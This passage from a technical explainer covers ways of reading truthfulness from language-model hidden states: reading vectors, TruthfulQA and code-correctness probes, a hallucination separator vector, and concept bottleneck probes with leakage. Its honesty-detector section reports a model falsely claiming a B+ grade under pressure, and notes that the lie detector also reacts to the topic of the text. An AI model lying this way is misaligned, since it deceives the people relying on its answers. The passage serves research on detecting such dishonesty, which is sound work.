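(2, 0.5), (2, 0.5), (2, −0.5), (2, −0.5)

Every pair shifts by 2 in the first entry, so this is the signal, while the second entry is noise. The average is (2, 0). Subtracting it leaves

(0, 0.5), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5), (0, −0.5)

All the remaining variation is in the second entry, so the first principal component is (0, 1) and the reading vector measures only noise. If we instead reverse the sign of every second difference first, we get

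(2, 0.5), (−2, −0.5), (2, −0.5), (−2, 0.5)

These average to (0, 0), so centring changes nothing. The variance is 4 in the first entry and 0.25 in the second, and the two entries are uncorrelated. The first principal component is now (1, 0), the shared shift, and it accounts for 94% of the variance.

This is why Zou and colleagues multiply the difference for the i-th pair by (−1)^i when they study functions. For concepts, they pair texts at random, which has a similar effect because the true text comes first in some pairs and the false text comes first in others.

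Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, analyse the extreme case where every difference is the same vector. Nothing varies after centring, so the first principal component is undefined. Averaging the differences, however, gives exactly the right direction. Their objection applies to PCA on differences that all have the same orientation. If the signs of the differences alternated, PCA would recover the direction too.

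The mean difference is also more reliable when the noise is large. If the second entries in the example were 3 and −3 instead of 0.5 and −0.5, the variances after the sign changes would be 4 and 9, and PCA would return the noise direction again. The mean difference would still be (2, 0). PCA therefore finds a concept only if the members of a pair differ more in that concept than in anything else.

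Later software offers several versions of the procedure. *Dialz* (2025), a toolkit for computing directions and adding them to a model's activations, uses PCA by default and offers the mean difference as an alternative. *EasySteer* (2025) can subtract each pair's midpoint from both of its members and apply PCA to all the results. Each pair then contributes a vector and its negative, so no alternation is necessary.

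PCA also does not determine the sign of its result, because v and −v describe the same line. *EasySteer* chooses the sign by comparing the average scores of the positive and negative examples, and reverses v if the negative ones score higher. This requires knowing which examples are positive and which are negative.

### Reading truthfulness on TruthfulQA

The best-known test of LAT uses a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, with one correct option per question. Zou and colleagues scored the options in three ways. The standard method picks the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability. A prompting heuristic has the model rate each option's truthfulness on a seven-step scale from "Very low" to "Very high", then averages the steps' values, which range from −1 to 1, weighted by the model's probability for each step. LAT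 picks the option with the highest dot product.

"Representation Engineering" fitted LAT on three small sets of examples: 50 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions; five examples written by LLaMA-2-Chat-13B; and TruthfulQA's six example questions, each with a false answer added by the same model. The table gives the percentage of questions that three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat answered correctly.

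| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.0 | 35.9 | 29.9 | 32.3 |
| Heuristic | 32.2 | 50.3 | 59.2 | 47.2 |
| LAT, science questions | 55.0 | 49.6 | 65.9 | 56.8 |
| LAT, generated examples | 58.9 | 53.1 | 69.8 | 60.6 |
| LAT, example questions | 58.2 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 60.7 |

On average, LAT beats both alternatives with all three sources. It falls behind only on the 13B model, where the heuristic scored 50.3% and LAT fitted on science questions scored 49.6%. That LAT result had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over 15 runs, so the two are effectively tied. The averages depend heavily on the 7B model, where the heuristic barely improves on the standard method and LAT leads the heuristic by at least 23 points. On the 13B model, LAT's largest lead over the heuristic is 4 points.

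Zou and colleagues attribute the low standard scores largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model's answers depart from its internal concept of truth. This seems too strong. The standard method measures how likely each answer is as text, and a popular misconception can be likely text without any intent to mislead. Asking the model for a rating also closes much of the gap. For the 70B model, this heuristic gains 29 points over the standard method, and LAT adds another 7 to 11. The results are good evidence that the hidden states contain more information about truth than the standard method extracts, but they don't show why the model prefers the false answers.

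TruthfulQA's answers are prewritten, so this is a paired-example test, not a test of catching the model's own hallucinations. It is also easier in that LAT only has to rank the options for one question, whereas a detector in use needs a threshold that works across questions. A reading vector whose scores vary with the question's topic could do well here and still detect hallucinations poorly.

Zou and colleagues also tested prompts with a misleading hint, in which the user suggests a randomly chosen rating. The next table shows TruthfulQA accuracy without and with the hint, for LAT fitted on science questions. In the last column, LAT reads the hidden state at "truth", the first token of "truthfulness".

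| Model | Heuristic | LAT, last token | LAT, "truth" token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32.2 → 27.3 | 53.9 → 37.9 | 52.0 → 49.2 |
| 13B | 50.3 → 39.5 | 49.7 → 37.8 | 56.8 → 56.2 |
| 70B | 59.2 → 48.2 | 64.3 → 58.1 | 69.5 → 63.1 |

The paper's conclusion that hints affect LAT less than they affect the heuristic holds for every model at the "truth" token, but only for the largest model at the last token, which is LAT's default. There, the 7B and 13B models lost a larger share of their accuracy with LAT than with the heuristic. By the last token, the hidden state presumably reflects what the model is about to say, including any tendency to agree with the user.

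### How far the method is unsupervised

Zou and colleagues describe LAT as unsupervised because PCA receives no labels, but they used labelled examples to choose the layer and sign of the direction. PCA produces one direction per layer and doesn't determine its sign, so a model with 32 layers yields 64 candidates. The science questions had 25 labelled validation examples and the generated set had five. They used the six example questions for both fitting and validation.

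Choosing the wrong sign would make LAT pick the least truthful option. The choice of layer matters less, but for the 13B model and the example questions, accuracy was 54.2% with the layer chosen on validation examples and 64.2% with the best layer in hindsight. In the other eight cases, the gap was between 0.2 and 5.9 points.

The prompts and examples also provide a form of supervision. The prompt names the concept, and adding a false answer to each example question requires knowing which answer is true. For functions, researchers know which instruction produced each hidden state. In their work on power-seeking, Zou and colleagues found that reading vectors generalised better when they used labelled rankings to build pairs with larger gaps in power.

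LAT therefore does need labels, but only a few. This is still useful because the direction comes from unlabelled text, and a handful of labels can't normally determine thousands of weights. It is unclear whether leaving the labels out of the fit helps, because the TruthfulQA comparison doesn't include a mean-difference or logistic probe trained on the same few examples.

LAT did better than contrast-consistent search, the earlier method that also fits a direction without labels. On six language-understanding tasks with DeBERTa, a model that reads text in both directions, LAT averaged 82% and contrast-consistent search averaged 69%. Zou and colleagues took the 69% figure from Burns and colleagues rather than rerunning the method, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap.

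Another test compared LAT with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes a few solved examples, on five ordinary question-answering benchmarks and three sizes of LLaMA-2 model. LAT used the same number of examples and had a higher average score on each benchmark, with gains ranging from 0.8 points on commonsense questions to about 11 on two others. It scored higher in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

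These figures are averages over ten random draws of examples, and according to the paper's appendix, a small fraction of runs may do much worse. The reason given is the same as in the worked example with large noise. If a small sample varies more in some superficial feature than in correctness, the first principal component follows that feature. A single LAT fit on a few examples therefore needs to be checked on labelled data before anyone relies on it.

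### The honesty detector

Zou and colleagues treated truthfulness as a concept for TruthfulQA and honesty as a function for lie detection. For lie detection, they took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset, put each one after an instruction to pretend to be honest and after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest, and fitted a reading vector at each layer. On held-out examples, the vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy.

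The 90% figure is weak evidence that the vector can detect false statements. The statements were true under both instructions, so the figure measures how well the vector detects an instruction to be dishonest. Such an instruction may well produce the same internal state as real dishonesty, but it could also produce a state more specific to role-play, and the figure doesn't show which.

To turn the reading vectors into a detector, Zou and colleagues summed the negated honesty scores over the middle 20 layers, where reading worked best:

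lie score at token t = −Σ_l v_l · h_{l,t}

Here h_{l,t} is the hidden state at layer l and token t. The detector was tested on situations in which the model had a reason to lie but had not been told to. In one, a student has secretly thrown out a teacher's gradebook after getting a D−, and the teacher asks everyone for their grades. The model answered "D−", and the detector showed some activity. After a prompt that stressed how much a bad grade would hurt, the model claimed a B+ and the lie score rose.

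The model's probabilities suggest that the activity in the first case was not simply a false alarm. When it named the grade, the model gave D a probability of 39.8%, C 37.3%, B 11.6% and A 11.3%. It output D, the most likely token, but sampling from these probabilities would have produced a false grade about 60% of the time.

The detector also responded to phrases about lying, such as the model's remark that a grade was not "too high that it would raise suspicion". A model that explains how a fraud works could therefore trigger it without saying anything untrue. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text. Both detectors seem to respond partly to the topic of the text, not only to what the model is doing.

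Zou and colleagues report that the detector could identify hallucinations as well as deliberate falsehoods and misleading statements. They support this with individual examples, give no accuracy, AUROC or false-alarm rate for hallucinations, and leave a comprehensive evaluation to future research. The detector may have limited success with hallucinations because a model that invents a date may have no dishonest state to detect. Zou and colleagues also found that adding the reading vectors to the activations could make the model more honest. This suggests that the direction affects behaviour, but it doesn't measure how well the direction detects hallucinations.

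### Reading the correctness of code

Programs are useful for testing LAT because software tests can determine whether they are correct. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) applied LAT to pairs of correct and incorrect programs for the same task, using four models with seven to eight billion parameters each. Each test question had one correct program and three incorrect ones, and LAT chose the program with the highest score.

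They used 457 difficult tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of realistic programming problems. They fitted the direction on 10% of the tasks, chose the layer on another 10%, and tested on the rest. They also fitted the direction on MBPP+, a set of beginners' problems, and on pairs written by a language model. The table gives accuracy in percent. Random choice scored 27.5%. The self-rating column shows the better of two methods that ask the model about the program.

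| Model | Likelihood | Self-rating | LAT, same tasks | LAT from MBPP+ | LAT from model-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 5.7 | 28.9 | 51.1 | 47.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen | 5.0 | 41.1 | 54.4 | 40.2 | 12.2 |
| CodeLlama | 4.8 | 24.7 | 50.3 | 25.8 | 22.2 |
| OpenCoder | 6.4 | 27.3 | 56.3 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

LAT clearly performs best when fitted on the same kind of task, but this result may be confounded. In the likelihood column, picking the most likely program does far worse than chance, which should happen only if likelihood is strongly related to the label. The correct programs were the benchmark's reference solutions, while the incorrect ones came from Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini. A direction that separates reference solutions from model-written code would therefore do well without tracking correctness.

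The transfer results partly fit this explanation. MBPP+ pairs also contrast reference solutions with a model's failed attempts, and their direction transferred well for Mistral. When a single model wrote both programs in each pair, the direction fell below chance for two of the four models. However, each fit used only five of these model-written pairs, which alone could explain erratic results. On HumanEval, an easier benchmark, the same pairs gave Qwen 63.0%, slightly more than the 60.7% from HumanEval's own tasks, which counts against the confound.

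Ranking several programs sampled from one model is a fairer test, because authorship can't reveal which program is correct. On HumanEval, choosing by LAT raised the share of tasks solved with a single program by 21.3% on average, compared with 17.7% for RankEF, a method trained to rank programs. On BigCodeBench the gain was 51.1%, but picking a sample at random already gave 32.5%. LAT seems to detect something about correctness, though less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

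### A vector that separates true from false answers

A reading vector leaves the model's hidden states unchanged. Park, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* that these states are not ideal for detecting hallucinations, because training rewards a model for producing likely text, not for separating true text from false. Their Truthfulness Separator Vector changes the hidden states to make true and false text easier to distinguish.

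After the model has finished its answer, they process the question and answer again and add the same vector v to the hidden state of every token at one layer:

h ← h + λv

The number λ sets how strongly the vector is added. Adding the same vector to two hidden states leaves the difference between them unchanged, so it can't separate them at that layer. The separation arises in later layers, where nonlinear computations can affect the two shifted states differently. Park and colleagues found that adding the vector fairly early, between about the 4th and 10th layers, worked best.

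At the final layer they take the hidden state of the last token and scale it to length 1. They call the result r and compare it with two prototypes, μ_T for truthful answers and μ_H for hallucinated ones, which are roughly the average directions of the two classes. The truthfulness score is

S = exp(κ μ_T · r) / [exp(κ μ_T · r) + exp(κ μ_H · r)]

where κ sets how sharply the score changes. This equals σ(κ(μ_T − μ_H) · r), so the last step is a linear probe whose weights come from the difference between the prototypes. The new element is the trained vector v, which has only about 4,000 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues leave the model's own weights unchanged, and removing v restores its normal behaviour.

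Training has two stages. The first uses 32 labelled answers for TruthfulQA, or 64 for the other datasets, to adjust v so that answers in each class cluster around that class's prototype. The second assigns provisional labels to unlabelled answers, keeping the share of hallucinations close to that in the labelled set. It then adds the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the training data and repeats the training. On TruthfulQA, about 95% of those provisional labels were correct. Park and colleagues also set aside 100 question-answer pairs for validation, so the full procedure probably depends on more labels than the 32 they emphasise.

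The method was tested on answers the models generated themselves, which is closer to real hallucination detection than TruthfulQA's prewritten options. The table gives AUROC. SAPLMA, the small neural network introduced by Azaria and Mitchell, was trained with labels for the entire training set.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
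| Llama-3.1-8B | SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Separator vector | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SAPLMA | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Separator vector | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The separator vector needs far fewer labels than SAPLMA and matches or beats it in most cases. Its lead is large for both models on NQ Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. SAPLMA does better on TriviaQA with Qwen, at 0.82 against 0.80. When Park and colleagues trained the vector for Llama on one dataset and tested it on another, AUROC was 0.04 to 0.12 lower than when they trained it on questions from the test dataset.

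The labels are less reliable than those from software tests. An answer counted as truthful if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answer, so a correct answer with unusual wording could count as a hallucination. Park and colleagues repeated the evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge and report that the method still worked well.

Training only the prototypes, without the added vector, gave an AUROC of 0.52 on TruthfulQA, which is close to guessing. Adding the vector and training it on the labelled answers alone raised this to 0.81. The original hidden states already contained information about truthfulness, since SAPLMA reached 0.78 on TruthfulQA without changing them. The vector seems to bring that information into a form that two prototypes can separate.

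## Concept bottleneck probes

A linear probe or a reading vector returns a single score for truth. If it flags an answer, a user can't tell whether the hidden state reflected an unfamiliar name, a conflict with the source, or only the style of the text. A concept bottleneck probe computes its output only from its scores for named concepts, so a user can see which concepts contributed to the flag.

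### From inputs to concepts to labels

The design comes from research on images. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gives the example of a radiologist working with a model that grades arthritis in knee x-rays. She may want to know whether the model gave a severe grade because it detected a bone spur, and what grade it would give if she told it the spur was only a flaw in the image. An ordinary neural network predicts the grade directly from the pixels, so she can't find out either of these things.

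A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The function g turns the input x into k concept values, and the function f turns those values into a predicted label:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The input can affect the label only through the k values, so they form a bottleneck. Training requires examples that people have marked with both the label and the concepts, but the trained model needs only the input.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts:

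- Independent training fits g to predict the true concepts and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concepts. In use, f receives g's predictions instead.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way and then fits f to g's predictions, so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising (label loss) + λ (concept loss).

With a large λ, joint training mainly optimizes the accuracy of the concept values. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network with a k-unit hidden layer.

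*Concept Bottleneck Models* tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. In the table, the x-ray columns give the root mean square error (RMSE, a measure of typical error size) and the bird columns give the percentage of wrong predictions. The ordinary network does not output concept values, so its concept errors come from linear probes fitted to it after training.

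| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. It raised the error on the birds by 2.4 points with joint training and by more than 6 points with the other two schemes.

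On the birds, the linear probes made nearly three times as many concept errors as the models trained to represent those concepts. The linear probes are the more relevant comparison for reading concepts from a language model, because a concept bottleneck probe also reads a network that nobody trained to represent its concepts. It may have the same difficulty. Its explanations are only as good as its concept scores, so researchers need to check the accuracy of each score.

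### The same structure on a hidden state

To turn the model into a probe, we replace the input x with a hidden state h and leave the language model fixed. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, use the simplest version, in which both steps are linear:

c = Qh

p = σ(w · c + b)

Each row of the matrix Q is the direction for one concept, and c lists the resulting scores. The weights w say how much each concept counts towards the label. Substituting the first line into the second gives

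w · c = w · (Qh) = (Qᵀw) · h

The vector Qᵀw is the sum of the concept directions, each multiplied by its weight. The two steps are therefore equivalent to one dot product with the hidden state, as in a linear truthfulness probe.

Suppose there are two concepts, with directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) and weights 2 and −1. For the hidden state (2, 1, 3), the concept scores are 5 and −2, so the label score is 2 × 5 + (−1) × (−2) = 12. The combined direction is 2 × (1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, −1) = (2, −1, 3), and its dot product with the hidden state gives the same label score, 4 − 1 + 9 = 12.

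A linear concept bottleneck probe is thus a linear probe whose direction must be a combination of the concept directions. Without penalties on the weights, it can't fit the training data better than an unconstrained linear probe, which could use the same direction. It fits worse if the best direction isn't such a combination. If there are as many linearly independent concept directions as entries in the hidden state, the constraint disappears, because their combinations include every direction.

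The confined probe may still do better on new data because it has fewer numbers to fit. With three concepts, the second step has only three weights and a bias, so a few dozen labelled examples may be enough to fit it. But for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the concept directions contain another 12,288 weights, and fitting them requires concept labels. The smaller second step therefore helps mainly when concept labels are easy to get or researchers can reuse existing concept detectors.

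Many designs put a sigmoid between the steps, so that each concept score lies between 0 and 1:

c_j = σ(q_j · h + a_j)

The probe is now a small neural network with one hidden layer, so it no longer collapses into a linear probe and can fit patterns that a linear probe can't. If hallucinations were most common in moderately specific answers, for example, the probe could give a positive weight to "fairly specific" and a negative weight to "very specific", even if both scores came from the same direction with different cut-offs. A linear probe could only make the risk rise or fall steadily along that direction. But the new probe still uses only the hidden state's k dot products with the concept directions, so it loses any information perpendicular to all of them.

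A probe with linear parts is still a confined linear probe if it passes its concept scores to f before applying the sigmoid, as Koh and colleagues do in their sequential and joint classifiers. This is true even if the probe displays the scores as probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose a user gives a language model a document about a small museum and asks who founded the museum. The model confidently names a little-known person. A concept bottleneck probe with three concepts might produce the following numbers, which are invented for illustration.

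| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure entity | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Confident tone | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Supported by source | 0.1 | −2.0 | −0.20 |

The contributions add up to 1.95. Adding the bias of −1 gives 0.95, so the estimated probability of a hallucination is σ(0.95) = 0.72.

The table shows the reasons for the verdict, but the size of each reason depends on what we compare it with. "Supported by source" has the smallest contribution, yet raising its score from 0.1 to 1 would lower the total by 1.8, a bigger change than removing either of the other contributions.

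Suppose the user finds the founder's name in an appendix and sets the support score to 0.9. The score's contribution becomes −1.8 and the total becomes −0.65. The probability falls to 0.34, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the alarm switches off.

Editing a concept score changes the probe's verdict but not the model's answer, because the probe reads the hidden state without altering it. Changing the answer would require writing the new concept value into the model's activations while it runs. The edit also changes only the probe's estimate of how well the source supports the answer, not the support itself. Setting the score to 0.9 for a name that appears nowhere in the source would therefore produce a wrong verdict.

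Koh and colleagues found that correcting concept mistakes in this way substantially improved their models' accuracy. The benefit depends on each score measuring its concept and little else.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information about the label that doesn't belong to the concept. Suppose every answer in a dataset has a confident tone, so tone doesn't help identify hallucinations. A probe might still give a tone score of 0.8 to every sound answer and 0.9 to every hallucinated one. A cut-off of 0.5 correctly classifies every answer as confident. Applying a weight of 100 and a bias of −85 to the tone score gives label scores of −5 and 5, which perfectly separate the sound answers from the hallucinated ones. The probe's explanation would wrongly attribute the flags to confident tone.

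Joint training encourages leakage because it also adjusts the concept scores to reduce the label loss. In a linear probe, leakage tilts the direction for tone towards whatever direction best predicts hallucination. A small tilt can leave the accuracy of the tone score unchanged.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found strong evidence of leakage in the x-ray models. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The predictor's RMSE for the grade was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Independently trained models did about as well, with 0.58 to 0.79. Jointly trained models did much better, with 0.44 to 0.50, so their concept scores must carry information about the grade beyond the concept itself.

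Independent training doesn't reward leakage, but it also doesn't guarantee that a score measures its concept. Margeloiu and colleagues used methods that estimate which pixels affect a score, and found that the score for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird under both joint and independent training. They caution that these methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. Still, a detector could plausibly use other parts of the bird, because wing pattern is correlated with species and therefore with the bird's other features. In the museum example, a score for "supported by source" could likewise depend on whether names are familiar, if familiar names usually come from the source.

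Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each component of the bottleneck to predict its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective. They argue that the usual design therefore limits how many values pass through the bottleneck, but not what information those values contain.

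Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, adds a term to the loss so that the score can be predicted from the concept, as well as the concept from the score. For a yes-or-no concept, the target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance between the score and its target. Training also adds random noise to the scores, with standard deviation 1. In the example about tone, the penalty would push the scores of all the confident answers towards 3, and the noise would hide any small difference left between the scores of correct and hallucinated answers.

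A simpler remedy is to pass the label predictor only a yes or no for each concept. This blocks information hidden in small differences between scores, but it also loses useful detail, such as whether support is partial or full.

Either remedy can reduce accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues point out that leakage arises when the concepts don't fully determine the label, which is usually the case in practice. The leaked information then makes up for missing concepts. If a probe's accuracy falls when its designers suppress leakage, it was probably relying on information missing from its explanations.

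Leakage also makes edits less reliable. If a tone score contains information about hallucination, overwriting the score changes that information as well as the tone. Choosing the new value is also difficult, because no finite pre-sigmoid score corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. The common solution is to use the 95th percentile of the scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".

*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that correcting concepts generally helped most after independent training. It suggests this is because only independent training fits the label predictor f to true concept values, which are what f receives when someone corrects the concepts. On SkinCon, a dataset of skin images, corrections increased the label error of models trained sequentially or jointly. There is therefore good reason to train a probe independently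 if people will correct its concepts by hand, even if joint training gives a higher AUROC.

### Swapping concept detectors

If a score measures the tone of an answer, any label predictor that takes a tone score as input should be able to use it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* by training several models with the same concepts and combining the concept detector of one with the label predictor of another. If a detector's scores follow a code that only its own predictor has learned, the combination should fail.

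They used an artificial dataset of coloured shapes, with ten concepts and five classes, and varied the weight λ on the concept loss in joint training. All figures are percentages.

| λ | Accuracy, own detector | Accuracy, swapped detector | Concepts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |

With little weight on the concepts, the models classified nearly every image correctly even though their concept scores were about as accurate as chance. Swapping the detectors reduced accuracy to about chance.

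On the bird photographs, with a weight of 1, swapping lowered the score only from 70.7% to 70.2%, so joint training does not always ruin the concepts. Koh and colleagues, and later Margeloiu and colleagues, used a weight of 0.01 for the birds, although weights are hard to compare across differently defined losses. The x-ray results show that a weight of 1 is not always enough to prevent leakage.

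Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried to reduce private codes by training each detector with five label predictors at once and removing a random fifth of the concept scores from each predictor's input. At λ = 0.1 this raised the swapped accuracy from 26% to 49%, but giving the concepts more weight worked far better.

The swap test misses any leak that the models share. If confident answers in the training data are usually wrong, every tone detector may learn to respond to errors, and the detectors will still be interchangeable. The test also needs to be adapted for probes, because logistic regression with a penalty has only one best solution. Refitting an independent concept detector on the same hidden states gives the same direction, so the swap succeeds trivially. The detectors would have to be trained on different examples.

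Disagreement between detectors can also show which score to distrust on a given input. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, five detectors gave probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that its legs were grey. The model misidentified the species, and this concept accounted for much of the uncertainty in its prediction. A hallucination probe could show a similar spread next to each concept, so that users would know which to check first.

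### Missing concepts

Suppressing leakage doesn't help if the list of concepts is incomplete. In the museum example, the source might be wrong. None of the three concepts covers that case, so the probe would classify a false answer as safe if the source supported it well.

Parisini and colleagues examine how a missing concept can make the known ones appear to contradict each other, an effect they call concept frustration. They imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. This person expects that moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. On a round Earth, however, travelling downwards brings them closer to both, which they can't make sense of without the concept of depth.

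Hallucination detection could have a similar problem. Suppose that hedged answers usually contain fewer precise details, but long answers contain more hedging and more detail. If a probe scores hedging and detail but not length, the two scores would move in opposite directions in some comparisons and rise together in others.

To find such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare the known concept directions with directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, which it learns without concept labels. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to an SAE feature. The three are frustrated if

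sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁S₂)

Hedging and detail have a negative similarity to each other, but each has a positive similarity to answer length. The product of the two similarities to answer length is positive, so its sign conflicts with that of the similarity between hedging and detail.

The similarity measure counts only differences that affect the prediction of a separate, unconfined classifier, especially near its decision boundary. In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, frustration was significantly higher on the round Earth than on the flat one by this measure (p = 0.005). With ordinary dot products instead, the difference was not significant (p = 0.12).

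This method works only if the unconfined classifier is nonlinear. If it were a linear probe, only one direction would affect its prediction, and every similarity would be 1 or −1, depending on whether the two vectors pointed the same way along that direction. The signs could then never conflict, so a linear truthfulness probe can't serve as the reference for finding frustrated concepts.

Parisini and colleagues also report detecting frustration in real language and vision tasks, and that adding the missing concept changed how the known concepts related to one another. The measure points to an unnamed SAE feature, so someone still has to work out what the missing concept is.

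Another response is to let some information from the hidden state bypass the concepts. This restores accuracy but weakens the explanation, because a user who corrects the support score can't be sure that the verdict reflects the correction.

### Bottlenecks built into language models

Some researchers put the concept layer inside the language model instead of reading a fixed one. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, do this for text classification, and also built a version that generates text. Their method, CB-LLM, trains a classifier in five steps:

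1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, giving between 208 and 476 per dataset.
2. A text-embedding model scores every text by its similarity to each concept.
3. A correction step sets some of these scores to zero.
4. The language model and a new concept layer learn to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear layer learns to predict the class from the concept layer, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at zero.

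People don't have to label the concepts, so the method is practical for datasets with more than half a million texts. The table gives the accuracy of versions based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. The third column gives the results when a larger language model labelled the concepts for 1,000 texts per dataset. The last column is for RoBERTa trained without a bottleneck.

| Dataset | CB-LLM, no correction | CB-LLM, corrected | Concepts labelled by a model | No bottleneck |
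|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 90.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.1 | 98.1 | 95.3 | 97.8 |
| AG News (news topics) | 90.1 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 95.1 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 98.3 | 99.3 | 98.4 | 99.2 |

The corrected version closely matches ordinary training. Without the correction, CB-LLM performs worse than the model-labelled concepts on three of the four datasets, although the paper's text describes it as significantly better.

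The correction step uses the class label to improve accuracy by about 3.6 points on average. It keeps a concept's score only if the score is positive and the concept came from ChatGPT's list for the text's true class. If a positive restaurant review complains about slow service, the target for "slow service" becomes zero because that concept belongs to the negative class. The concept layer therefore learns something closer to "slow service in a negative review" than to "slow service" alone.

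The test accuracy is still valid, since the correction uses class labels only in training. But the gain is not evidence that the concepts explain the class better, because the concept targets now encode the class label. In a hallucination probe, the same step would set "supported by source" to zero for every hallucinated answer, including those that mix supported and unsupported claims, so the support score would duplicate the final verdict.

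*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger model of this kind, Guide Labs' Steerling-8B. It is an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model, which learns to write by filling in masked tokens. Its concept layer sits between the transformer and the output layer, which turns a hidden state into a score, or logit, for each possible token.

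The bottleneck is additive. It expresses the final hidden state as a sum of a part for known concepts, a part for unknown concepts and a residual:

h = h_known + h_unknown + r

The output layer is linear, so the logit of a token y splits in the same way:

W_y · h = W_y · h_known + W_y · h_unknown + W_y · r

Known concepts have names and training labels. Unknown concepts, which have neither, capture information that the known ones miss, and the residual holds whatever remains. For example, a logit of 6 for "Sydney" might be the sum of 2.5 from known concepts, 2 from unknown concepts and 1.5 from the residual.

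The three logit contributions add up exactly, but they would for any way of dividing the hidden state into three parts, so the exact sum doesn't show that the concept names are correct. Whether the 2.5 has a meaningful explanation depends on how well the known concepts match their names and how much of the prediction comes from the other two parts.

Guide Labs had to create the concept labels, which it did with a pipeline called Atlas. Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens. The company trained Steerling-8B on about 1.35 trillion tokens in total. The model's average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of the scores of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

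Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer, across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. The penalty from adding the layer stayed small and did not grow with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. These are the developer's own measurements, but they count against the idea that concept layers only work in small models.

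Unlike a probe, Steerling-8B uses its concepts to generate text, so changing a concept can change the next token. Changing a probe's concept score affects only the probe's classification. Steerling-8B's concept layer predicts tokens rather than classifying answers as hallucinated or not, so a hallucination detector would still need a classifier on top of the concept scores.

### Sparse features as concepts

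With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers do not need to list concepts in advance. They train the SAE on a fixed model's hidden states, treat its features as candidate concepts, and name them afterwards by looking at what activates them. A linear classifier on these features can learn functions of the hidden state that a linear truthfulness probe cannot, because the encoder sets weak activations to zero and there are usually more features than entries in the hidden state.

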